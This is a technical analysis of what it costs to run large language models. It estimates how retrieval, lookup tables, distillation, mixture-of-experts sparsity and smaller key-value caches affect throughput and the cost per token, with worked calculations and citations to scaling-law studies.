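With retrieval, the facts stay in a searchable collection of documents, and software copies the relevant passages into the model's context. Storing the documents is cheap, but every passage takes up context. In the reference case, 2,000 tokens of retrieved text add 0.14 GB to the key-value cache, and prefilling them takes about 3.6 milliseconds of the machine's arithmetic time.

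Whether retrieval saves money depends on the length of the context. Suppose it halves the weights to 250 GB without changing the number of active parameters. For an agent with 100,000 tokens already in its cache, a 500-token answer then costs about 14 percent less, even with the retrieved text. For a short chat with a 2,000-token prompt, the retrieved text doubles the context and the prefill, and the same answer costs nearly twice as much. Keeping the facts in the weights is therefore cheaper for short chats that need a lookup every time.

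Retrieval also adds delay. At 43 tokens a second, the model takes 0.7 seconds to write a 30-token search query before the search begins. While an agent waits for the result, its cache occupies memory that the machine could use to serve another request, so each second of waiting can cost as much as generating 43 tokens. A search also finds only what the model searches for, whereas facts in the weights can influence an answer without a query.

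A lookup table inside the model avoids the extra context. The table is a long list of trained vectors. The model reads only a few of them for each token, so enlarging the table adds almost no arithmetic. DeepSeek's Engram design combines such a table with a mixture of experts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes a version with 39.5 billion parameters, of which 18.5 billion are in the table. This version needs the same computation per token as one with 27 billion parameters and a smaller table.

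Keeping the table in the server's ordinary memory instead of on the accelerators could save money. If half of the reference model's weights could move there, throughput at long context would rise by 25 percent, the same gain as from 2-bit weights. The traffic would be modest. If each token needed 100 kB from the table, the machine would fetch 0.6 GB a second at long context and about 30 GB a second with short chats. Delay is the harder problem. The machine can fetch the vectors before the layer needs them if the table's addresses depend only on the text so far, but the chips have to wait if the addresses depend on the result of an earlier layer.

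DeepSeek's Engram models are about 1/25 the size of the reference case and were trained on 262 billion tokens, a small fraction of what a leading model gets. They also use the table to add parameters while keeping the amount of computation fixed. How many ordinary weights a table could replace at fixed capability is still unknown.

Storing the same facts more densely could cut the cost of output at long context by an estimated factor of 1.05 to 1.25, most likely about 1.1. If most of the facts moved out of the accelerators' memory, the factor could reach 1.4. These factors can't be multiplied by those for lower precision, because lower precision shrinks the same weights. Storing facts doesn't limit the number of active parameters in the same way, because a sparse model can keep facts in experts it seldom uses.

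## Moving capability into a smaller model

Facts need a minimum amount of storage, but nobody has found such a minimum for skills like debugging a program or working through a proof. A developer can therefore try to give a smaller model the skills of a larger one. In distillation, a small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model. The alternative is to train the small model without a teacher, on far more text than would make sense if training were the only cost.

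### Learning from a teacher

In ordinary training, the target at each position is the single token that came next in the text. If a sentence reads "she put the cup on the table", only "table" counts as right. A teacher might give "table" 50 percent, "counter" 20 percent and "shelf" 10 percent, so the student can learn more from the same sentence. The student's loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

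loss = −Σ p_T(v) × log p_S(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that students trained only on the teacher's top choice became overconfident, because they never learned how likely the alternatives were.

A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can still train the student on text that the teacher wrote, with the ordinary loss. The drawback is that the student practises only on the teacher's text. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher wouldn't have made, it has to continue from a situation it never practised, and further mistakes follow. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives these compounding errors as a reason for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher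 scores each token of it. The loss is

loss = average over the student's answers of Σ_t Σ_v p_S(v) × log ( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

The outer sum runs over the positions t in the answer and the inner sum over the vocabulary. Both probabilities depend on the question and the tokens the student has generated so far. This loss, the reverse KL divergence, is high when the student assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

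The inner sum takes a lot of computation when the vocabulary is large. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), most developers use only the token the student chose, with log p_T − log p_S as its reward. The reward is −2.3 if the student gave that token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 5 percent, and +0.7 if the student gave it 40 percent and the teacher 80. As a compromise, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares the two models on the student's 16 most likely tokens.

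Reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer, whereas on-policy distillation gives one for every token, which provides far more information. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced a result from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in which the method matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks for a fraction of the cost. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports a score of 70 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam with about a tenth of the computing. These savings make good small models cheaper to train, but don't change what a model of a given size costs to run.

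Distillation can also merge several specialist models into one that isn't necessarily smaller. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which one student has several teachers, each a specialist in one field, and learns from whichever teacher fits the question. A comparison by the infrastructure company VESSL AI lists DeepSeek V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as models that merge specialists this way, and Qwen3 as a model that uses distillation for compression.

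### Replacing parameters with training tokens

A scaling law gives the price of the rival method. Busbridge and colleagues fitted this one to 73 ordinary training runs:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted values are E = 1.220, A = 3,355, B = 18,186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452. Halving N multiplies the first term in the bracket by 2^0.408, or 1.33. To restore the loss, the second term must shrink by 0.33 × A / N^α, which takes more tokens. The second term can't fall below zero, so if it is already smaller than that amount, no number of tokens will make up for the lost parameters.

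For a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a replacement with 4 billion, the formula gives:

| Tokens for the 8-billion model | Tokens for the 4-billion model | Ratio | Output after which the extra training pays off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160 billion (20 per parameter) | 470 billion | 2.9 | 0.4 trillion tokens |
| 400 billion | 2.5 trillion | 6.4 | 5 trillion tokens |
| 800 billion | 18 trillion | 23 | 50 trillion tokens |
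| over 1.6 trillion (200 per parameter) | no amount suffices | | |

As a rule of thumb, training on 20 tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least training compute. Halving the model from there while keeping the same loss takes 1.5 times as much training compute, which the savings from running a smaller model soon offset. The last column counts only arithmetic, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token in training and 2 in use. The fit is based on runs of up to 512 billion tokens, so the lower rows are extrapolations.

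Developers have long trained models on more tokens per parameter than the first row shows. Llama 3 8B, at roughly 2,000, is far above even the last row. By this formula, no amount of the same kind of text would let a 4-billion-parameter model match Llama 3 8B's loss.

The formula is harder to apply to the reference case because it describes dense models. Suppose the developer trained the reference model on 15 trillion tokens. If all its trillion parameters count, a model half the size would need about 43 trillion tokens to match it. If only the 32 billion active parameters count, the limit is about 6 trillion tokens, which the developer has already passed. The answer should lie between the two. Neither calculation accounts for better text or a better design, which change the formula's constants.

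### When a teacher beats more text

A teacher doesn't remove that limit. Busbridge and colleagues find that with unlimited data and the best possible teacher, a student reaches the same loss as a model of its size trained without a teacher. But a teacher can help the student reach that loss with less data.

Their study used models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and English web text. In one set of runs, they distilled each of six teachers into students of many sizes, at several training budgets. In another, they fixed the student and varied the teacher's size and training length. By fitting the results of 697 distillations, they could predict a student's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size affected the student's loss only by changing the teacher's own loss.

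In the study, distillation reached a given loss with less compute than ordinary training if two conditions held. The student's training budget had to stay below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher had to exist already or be needed for other uses. A developer who needs just one small model and has no teacher is better off training it directly. Large AI companies meet the second condition because they train big models anyway. They may not meet the first, because production models train on trillions of tokens and ordinary training always caught up eventually in the study.

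A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for the student to imitate. In every series that Busbridge and colleagues ran, the difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities grew as the teacher improved. Past some point, this mismatch harms the student more than the better targets help. For small students with 198 million parameters, the mismatch was worst where the teacher was most confident.

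*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) looked for a rule that gives the best teacher size for each student size. Busbridge and colleagues explain the capacity gap by how well each model learns, which depends on training as well as size. Either way, a new frontier model doesn't automatically make the next small model better.

These results all concern loss on web text. Most models in the study scored close to chance on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (broad knowledge), so we can infer little from it about how well reasoning passes from teacher to student.

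### The Densing Law

A much more optimistic claim comes from comparing released models over time. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define the density of a model as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to match its benchmark score. The estimate uses two fitted curves. The first, fitted to small reference models, predicts loss on test answers from model size and training tokens. The second, fitted using larger models, predicts benchmark score from that loss. Working backwards from a model's score gives the matching loss, and then the reference model size that would produce it. Density is the effective parameter count divided by the actual one, so a model with 3 billion parameters that scores like a reference model with 9 billion has a density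 of 3.

Across 29 open base models and five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

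Part of the rise in density comes from longer training. Xiao and colleagues define the reference model as one trained on a trillion tokens, and they attribute much of the trend to more and better text. By the formula of Busbridge and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as an 18-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion. Longer training alone therefore gives the smaller model a density of 2.2, but by the same formula, the gains from longer training run out.

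Another weakness is that benchmark scores can inflate a model's measured density. Xiao and colleagues warn that some base models had already seen instruction data resembling the tests, and that some developers tune for benchmarks. The trend also follows only the best model at each date, so it is biased towards lucky results, as the frontier price trends are. It doesn't extend to rare facts, where Li found no significant gain at fixed size. *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* confirmed that result under several other statistical models. Sturb and LawrenceC, who carried out that check, call the Densing Law paper "very suspect" but point out that Li's test doesn't refute it for skills.

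A doubling every 3.5 months is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That tenfold reduction in three years implies a doubling every 11 months, whereas doubling every 3.5 months would give a factor of more than 1,000. The example is rough, and the smaller model may be better than the larger one. But *The Price of Progress* found that the frontier price of a fixed score on open models fell only about threefold a year after removing the effect of hardware. Model size could have fallen faster than price if answers got longer, but longer answers are unlikely to account for a factor of three or four every year.

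Skills per parameter have clearly improved, then, but probably at a rate closer to two- or threefold a year than to elevenfold.

### Pruning a large model first

A developer can also make a small model by pruning a large one, which means removing the parts that seem to matter least, such as whole layers or individual neurons. Distillation from the original then recovers some of the lost capability. The pruned model keeps most of what the large one learned, so it needs far less training than a new model.

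In older results, compressed models also usually kept less capability than their size would allow. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models from 2024 with their originals, including Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, both pruned and distilled from Llama 3.1 8B. Every compressed model except Gemma 2 9B, which Google had distilled from a larger model, had a lower density (the ratio of effective to actual parameters) than its original. At a lower density, a model cut to half its size keeps less than half of its effective parameters. They suspect that the developers stopped training too early. If so, pruning mainly saves training cost, and a developer who wants the best small model still has to pay for a long training run.

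### How a claimed equivalence goes wrong

Suppose a developer reports a student model half the size of its teacher, and both score 75 percent on a 200-question science exam. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between their scores is about 8.5 points either way, so the student could be several points worse than the teacher despite the equal scores.

Benchmarks may also cover only the kinds of problems the student model was trained on. Developers choose distillation questions with the usual benchmarks in mind, so a student can match its teacher on familiar kinds of problems but do worse than it on new ones. A student with fewer parameters will usually recall fewer rare facts.

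Long tasks magnify small differences between models, as they also do when weights are compressed. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that small models will come to equal large ones at predicting human text, because each further increase in computing lowers the loss by less. But in their calculation, the more correct steps in a row a task needs, the longer the large model keeps its lead. They are also unsure whether the convergence applies to models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, as the leading models now are.

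Their own data on released models are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models that cost 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens moved closer to the best models. When they compared models by parameter count instead, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed to stay constant or widen. Cheap models can catch up for reasons other than size, such as better serving software and lower margins.

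Distillation can also make a model worse at long reasoning. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained models using copies of themselves as teachers, and gave the teacher copy extra information, such as the solution to a problem. Across five reasoning models and three mathematics competitions, accuracy fell by up to 17 percent in relative terms. The student was as large as the teacher, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the loss. None of the studies above tests a teacher and its student on agent tasks that take hundreds of steps.

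### Checking a student against its teacher

A buyer or forecaster can test a claimed equivalence as follows:

1. Fix the tasks, the required score and the largest acceptable shortfall before running anything.
2. Give both models the same tools and the same limits on context and output. Record how many tokens each one uses.
3. Write new questions, or use ones published after both models finished training. To measure a difference to within 2 points at a score of 75 percent takes about 3,600 independent questions per model. Fewer will do if both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.
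4. Add rare facts, with and without a search tool, and problems from fields that the developer doesn't advertise.
5. Run tasks of 10, 50 and 200 steps and plot the success rate against length. A student that is equal at 10 steps and behind at 200 isn't equivalent for agent work.
6. Compare the two models by cost-of-pass, so that failed attempts count.

A buyer who can see both models' probabilities can do a quick first check on plain text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson calculate that the number of tokens needed to identify the better predictor with 95 percent confidence is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. By the formula in the section on training tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model with unlimited training differ in loss by 0.08, so telling them apart would take about 33 tokens on average. This check can show that the models differ, but not whether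 the difference matters for a particular task.

To measure what the teacher contributed, a developer needs to compare the student with a model of the same size trained on the same budget without a teacher. Otherwise, better data or longer training could explain the whole result.

### Half the parameters in the reference case

Halving the reference model to 500 billion parameters cuts its weights from 500 to 250 GB. The effect on cost depends on which parameters go, because the key-value cache grows with the number of layers. With 100,000 tokens of context:

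| Model | Cache per token | Requests in the batch | Throughput | Cost per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference case, 61 layers | 70 kB | 142 | 1 | $1.09 |
| Half as many experts, 61 layers | 70 kB | 178 | 1.25× | $0.88 |
| Smaller in depth and width, 48 layers | 55 kB | 227 | 1.6× | $0.69 |
| Half as many layers | 35 kB | 357 | 2.5× | $0.44 |

Removing experts saves no more than 2-bit weights would. Removing layers saves far more, because it shrinks the caches that fill most of the memory. But each layer is a step of computation, so a model with half as many layers is the least likely of the three to keep its teacher's abilities. The middle option, which shrinks depth and width together, is a fair basis for an estimate. The throughput ratios also hold for short chats of 2,000 tokens. In prefill, halving the active parameters halves the arithmetic on the weights.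 At 85 tokens a second per user, the 48-layer model serves about 72 requests instead of 39.

Small losses in reliability can cancel the savings from a smaller model. If the operator can detect failures and repeat the task, a student that runs at 1.6 times the teacher's throughput costs the same per successful task when its success rate is 63 percent of the teacher's. In a 200-step task, an average of one additional fatal error every 430 steps lowers the success rate that far.

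Some of this saving has already been made. An operator who replaces a trillion-parameter model with an existing distilled model of equal ability is catching up with the practice of 2026. Today's best small models have already been trained for a very long time with strong teachers, so repeating the recipe brings little. Further gains have to come from better data and training methods, which are still improving, and nobody has found a limit on the skills a small model can learn.

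For coding, mathematics and similar work, cutting parameters by a factor of two to four without losing capability seems plausible. If the smaller models were scaled down in both depth and width, the cost of output at long context would fall by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. Because performance on long tasks may suffer, the estimate here is 1.2 to 2.2, most likely about 1.5. For work that depends on broad factual knowledge, the estimate is 1.0 to 1.25. No published study measures either figure. Lowering precision also saves less in a smaller model. After halving to 48 layers, going from 4-bit to 2-bit weights would raise throughput by 10 percent instead of 25.

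## Using only part of the model for each token

A mixture-of-experts model keeps all its parameters but uses only a few of them for each token, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. How much money this saves depends on whether arithmetic or memory limits the machine.

### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model consists of attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes every token separately and holds most of the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks, called experts, replace it. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, set the pattern that later open models follow. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of its 61 layers each contain 256 routed experts and one shared expert, which processes every token.

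In each of these layers, a token goes through four steps:

1. The router compares the token's vector u with a learned vector e for each expert and calculates a score between 0 and 1, s = sigmoid (u · e).
2. It picks the eight routed experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights g that add up to 1.
4. The layer's output is u + shared expert (u) + Σ g × expert (u), where the sum runs over the eight chosen experts.

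If a smaller model picked only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their outputs would count for 60 and 40 percent.

Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. The other experts then learn little, and the other chips sit idle until the chips holding the busy experts finish. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven load to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a bias to each expert's score in step 2. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of each underloaded expert by the same amount. Step 3 still uses the original scores, so the bias affects which experts a token reaches but not how much weight each expert's output gets.

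DeepSeek spreads the experts over many chips. For prefill it uses groups of 32 chips, each holding eight experts and a copy of another heavily used one. The software updates its choice of copies about every ten minutes. For decode it uses groups of 320 chips, with one expert on each, and 64 of the chips hold the shared expert and copies of heavily used ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that keeps the shared and routed experts and the bias method. In its first few layers, a fixed formula based on the token's identity chooses the experts instead of a learned router.

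DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5 percent of its parameters for each token, and A.X K2 uses 4.8 percent. Kimi K2 uses 3.1 percent, with 8 of its 384 experts active, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of its 128 experts. Large open models in 2026 therefore use roughly 3 to 5 percent of their parameters for each token, and any further savings would have to come from lowering that share.

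### What the scaling laws measure

*Switch Transformers* (2021) showed that adding experts lowers the loss even if the arithmetic per token stays the same. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Parameters vs FLOPs* that, with fixed training compute and no limit on total size, the loss kept falling as the share of parameters left inactive for each token approached 100 percent. When the total size was also fixed, the loss was lowest at some smaller share, because a very sparse model of limited size has too few active parameters. The best share of active parameters fell as the total size grew and rose with the training budget. The fixed-size case is closer to an operator's problem, since the whole model has to fit in memory.

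*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) reached a similar result with more than 280 models, in which each token used one expert per layer. Under its scaling law, with a training budget of 10²⁴ FLOP and 16-bit weights, 16 experts is best if the model and its cache must fit into 640 GB, but a dense model is best if they must fit into 80 GB.

But a sparse model can also beat a dense one of the same total size. In a test with 1.1 billion parameters and equal training compute, models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model, with 36 and 61 percent less arithmetic per token. Because each token took less arithmetic, the sparse models could be trained on more text. This advantage shrinks when the dense model is also trained for a very long time, which is why the law predicts that dense models do better at high budgets and small memories.

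The most useful law for estimating headroom comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured how much more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss. For a training budget of 10²² FLOP and experts of the size they recommend, their fitted coefficients reduce to

compute advantage = (A + 0.0163)^(−0.65)

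where A is the share of experts that work on each token. At 3.1 percent the advantage is about 7. To test this, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better. But it has 17.5 billion parameters in total, so it takes up almost three times as much memory as the dense one.

Du credits DeepSeek-V3's design with an 18-fold cut in computing per token, the ratio of its 671 billion total parameters to the 37 billion it uses for each token. This compares it with a dense model of the same total size, which would be better. The law gives DeepSeek-V3's design an advantage of about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and about 12-fold if extrapolated to the compute used to train it. A dense model of equal quality would therefore have roughly 250 to 440 billion parameters and need less memory for its weights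 than DeepSeek-V3 does.

### Where the returns fade

As A shrinks, the constant 0.0163 starts to dominate the formula. Halving A from 50 to 25 percent raises the compute advantage by a factor of 1.54, but halving it from 2.1 to 1 percent raises it by a factor of only 1.24. Even with an infinite number of experts, the advantage would not exceed 14.5.

A sparser model of equal quality also needs more weights. If the share halves and the active parameters fall by a factor of 1.24, the total rises by a factor of 1.6. The table applies this to the reference case, treating all weights as experts and keeping the cache unchanged:

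| Share of experts per token | Compute advantage | Active parameters at equal loss | Size of weights | Requests with 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2% | 6.3 | 43 billion | 334 GB | 166 |
| 2.1% (reference case) | 8.5 | 32 billion | 500 GB | 142 |
| 1.0% | 10.5 | 26 billion | 808 GB | 98 |
| 0.5% | 12.1 | 22 billion | 1,400 GB | 13 |

On a single server, more sparsity makes long-context output more expensive. Throughput falls by 31 percent when each token uses 1 percent of the model. A somewhat denser model with the same loss would be cheaper to decode than the reference case, though its prefill would need a third more arithmetic.

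These figures are extrapolated from models far smaller than a trillion parameters. Tian and colleagues got the lowest loss at every training budget with the smallest share they tested, 0.8 percent, and found that the advantage of sparsity grows with the budget. If their law holds at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, going from 2.1 to 1 percent would cut arithmetic by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.24.

More recent work also finds no limit to useful sparsity when only arithmetic is counted. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at Tencent, reports that the best share of parameters to activate shrinks as models grow. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a law to models with up to 79 billion parameters. The loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the sparsest design they covered, with 98.5 percent of parameters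 inactive. When they instead fixed the hardware and time, at four servers with B200 chips for five days, a less sparse model did better because very sparse ones used the chips inefficiently. Their study is about training, but decode depends even more on memory.

### Recall and reasoning

All these laws predict the loss on ordinary text, but a low loss does not guarantee good reasoning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, rose steadily. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose and then fell, although the training loss kept improving. Among models with many active parameters, the denser ones were better at mathematics. Two programming tests showed the same pattern.

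Nakamura and colleagues point to two causes of the drop in reasoning. At equal training loss, models that used more experts per token reasoned better, so the amount of computation per token matters in itself. Reasoning also peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all parameters, and with more experts, each one sees less text. Neither reinforcement learning nor a majority vote over 128 answers removed the drop.

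DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 22 per parameter. The reference model would have 15 per parameter if its developer used 15 trillion tokens, and doubling the number of experts would reduce that to 7.5. If the peak is in the same place for large models, developers need much more text before making models sparser will improve their mathematics or coding. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more training data could move the optimum towards sparser models.

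Some of the drop could also come from poor tuning. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) reports that the best learning rate and batch size changed as the active share fell to as low as 1 in 64, based on 1,800 training runs. Nakamura and colleagues used one learning rate for all the models in their main comparison, but they still saw the effect when they varied it in a separate check. Abnar and colleagues independently found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss.

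Abnar and colleagues also found that writing out intermediate steps helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. A sparse model can thus make up for some of the missing computation by writing longer answers, but when decoding is memory-bound, each extra token costs as much as before.

### Less arithmetic without less cost

Suppose a developer manages to halve the reference model's active parameters to 16 billion, by choosing half as many experts per token, and keeps the total at a trillion. If the model lost no ability, the gains would be:

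| Work | Gain from halving the active parameters |
| --- | --- |
| Output at 100,000 tokens of context | none |
| Output in chats of 2,000 tokens | none |
| Output at 85 tokens a second per user, 100,000 tokens of context | 1.3× |
| Prefill of 2,000 tokens | 1.9× |
| Prefill of 100,000 tokens, without attention | 2× |
| Prefill of 100,000 tokens, with full attention | 1.2× |

The first two rows show no gain because the machine still needs 23.4 milliseconds to read its memory. The arithmetic on the weights falls from 0.25 to 0.13 milliseconds per step in the long-context case and from 12.7 to 6.4 in the short one, but it already took less time than the memory read. Short chats would gain only if smaller caches let the machine serve many more of them at once. Fast output gains because its batch is small, so choosing fewer experts per token means the machine reads fewer of them. It can then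 serve about 50 requests at that speed instead of 39.

In prefill, a 100,000-token prompt needs 2 × 32 billion × 100,000 = 6.4 PFLOP for the weights. That takes 0.18 seconds and costs about $0.0012, as much as generating 1,100 output tokens at that context length. Every token in the prompt also attends to all the tokens before it. With Kimi K2's 64 attention heads and DeepSeek-V3's vector sizes, ordinary attention adds about 12.5 PFLOP, which doesn't depend on the number of active parameters. Halving the active parameters halves the compute for the weights, but reduces the total only from 18.9 to 15.7 PFLOP. Sparse attention, covered in the next section, reduces the compute for attention.

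### The price of many experts

Large operators can save most of the memory that the experts take up by sharing one copy among many servers. Across 40 reference machines, the size of DeepSeek's decode group, 500 GB of weights take up less than 1 percent of the memory. Each machine then has room for about 210 long requests instead of 142, and the cost falls from $1.09 to about $0.73 per million tokens. DeepSeek already did this in 2024, so the saving can't be counted as a future reduction. Sharing also removes most of the benefit of compressing the weights at long context, because the weights then take up so little memory. But an operator needs more than 8,000 long requests at the same time to fill such a group.

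Spreading out the experts increases network traffic. Sending each token's vector to nine experts and back in each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 expert layers takes about 11 MB of traffic per token. In the 40-machine group, each chip handles about 27 long requests, and at 50 GB/s their traffic takes 6 milliseconds per step. The chips can send this data while they read their caches. With chats of 2,000 tokens, each chip would handle about 1,300 requests, and the traffic would take 0.3 seconds per step, more than ten times as long as reading the memory. Short chats therefore need either faster links or smaller groups.

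Traffic between chips can also slow prefill. On one reference machine with links of 900 GB/s per chip, moving 100,000 tokens among the experts takes up to 0.16 seconds, almost as long as the arithmetic on the weights. When DeepSeek trained V3, communication took about as long as computing. DeepSeek hides most of the communication time by overlapping the two, but in training this occupies 20 of each chip's 132 processing units. Halving the active parameters by choosing half as many experts per token also halves the traffic, but making each expert half as wide instead doesn't reduce it.

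Uneven load also slows processing, mostly in prefill, where a layer isn't finished until the busiest chip is done. If that chip receives 30 percent more tokens than the average, the arithmetic on the experts takes 30 percent longer. Uneven load matters less in long-context decode, because each chip reads the same amount of memory whether its experts handle two tokens or five.

DeepSeek's production figures show roughly how large the combined effect is. Each of its prefill nodes processed about 32,000 fresh tokens a second. At 74 billion FLOP per token, that is 2.4 PFLOP/s, or about 15 percent of the theoretical peak of the node's eight H800 chips in 8-bit arithmetic. Attention and quiet hours also account for some of the gap. Very sparse models could widen it, because, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* points out, reducing the arithmetic no longer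 shortens the computation when each expert gets too few tokens per step.

### Zeros and skipped layers

Other methods skip individual weights or whole layers, and they lose much of their theoretical gain in large batches.

Some chips can skip zeros in a fixed pattern, usually two in every group of four weights. This doubles the reference machine's rated arithmetic speed, so prefill could run up to twice as fast. Memory use falls by less than half, because each remaining weight has to be stored with its position. Four 4-bit weights take up 16 bits, and two of them with a 2-bit position each take up 12, so the weights shrink by a quarter. This raises throughput at long context by 13 percent, the same as 3-bit weights would. The model has also lost half of its weights, so at fixed capability it would need more of them to begin with.

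Activations can also be zero, and when an input to a matrix is zero, the chip needn't read the weights that multiply it. If the chip is serving a single user and half the activations are zero, it could skip half of the reading. But different requests have zeros in different places, and the chip can skip a weight only if no request needs it. In the reference case at long context, the average expert handles three tokens per step. If half the activations are zero, at random, 1 − 0.5³, or 88 percent, of the expert's weights are still needed, and the step gets only 4 percent shorter. With 90 percent zeros, throughput would rise by a factor of 1.3 at long context but hardly at all for short chats, where the average expert handles 149 tokens. Most current models use activation functions whose output is rarely exactly zero, so the developer has to round small values to zero and accept some error.

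A model can also skip layers for easy tokens, such as the second half of a common word. This saves arithmetic, but the machine still reads the layer's weights if any other request in the batch needs them. If each of 142 requests skipped a layer half the time, they would almost never all skip it in the same step. Later tokens may also need the keys and values from the skipped layer. The machine then has to compute them anyway, or the model has to be trained to work without them, which would at least shrink the cache.

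### What is left from the ratios of 2026

Using 1 percent of experts per token instead of 2 percent would reduce the arithmetic on the weights by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 at equal loss. Greater sparsity could raise that factor to at most about 2, even if the law holds at today's training budgets, and reasoning may get worse before then. Better routing and more training text could make greater sparsity practical, and fixed patterns of zeros could further reduce the arithmetic in prefill.

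The remaining factor from sparsity is therefore about 1.0 for output at long context, because arithmetic isn't the limit and the extra experts need memory. For fast output it is 1.0 to 1.2. For the weight arithmetic in prefill, a reasonable estimate is 1.1 to 1.5, most likely about 1.2. On a 100,000-token prompt with full attention, a factor of 1.2 would lower total arithmetic by only about 6 percent.

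## Shrinking the stored context (the key-value cache)

At 100,000 tokens of context, reading caches makes up two thirds of the reference case's cost per output token, so shrinking them can save more than shrinking the weights or using fewer active parameters. In an ordinary design such as Llama 3 70B, the cache per token is 2 (one key and one value) × 80 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers per head × 2 bytes per number, or 327,680 bytes. At that size, 100,000 tokens take up 33 GB.

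### Why agents depend on the cache

In each turn of an agent's work, the model writes a command, a tool runs it, and the software adds the result to the context. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of 100 turns adds 100 tokens from the model and 900 from the tool. The context ends at 110,000 tokens, of which the model wrote only 10,000.

Each turn starts from the whole history. Without a stored cache, the machine would prefill 5.95 million tokens over the run. If it keeps the cache between turns, it processes only the new tokens, about 100,000 in all. In the reference case, this cuts the cost of prefill from about $0.17 to $0.004. The 10,000 output tokens cost about $0.007.

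The cache also takes up memory while the agent waits for tool calls. If each call lasts 5 seconds, the agent spends 500 seconds waiting and about 230 writing. Keeping its cache on the accelerators the whole time triples how long that memory is occupied per output token, so operators move idle caches to ordinary memory or disk. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists prefill computation, cache storage and traffic between the two kinds of memory as the main obstacles to cheaper agents.

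### Fewer and shorter vectors

The largest savings come from the model's design, which the developer must choose before or during training. In the original transformer, every attention head has its own keys and values. Llama 3 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so its 64 query heads need only 8 sets. Without this sharing, its cache would take up 2.6 MB per token.

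Multi-head latent attention, which the reference case uses, shrinks the cache further. In each layer, a learned matrix turns the token's vector into 512 numbers, and 64 more encode its position. Every head derives its keys and values from these 576 numbers. At 2 bytes each over 61 layers, they take up 70 kB per token, compared with 250 kB for grouped-query attention with 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each.

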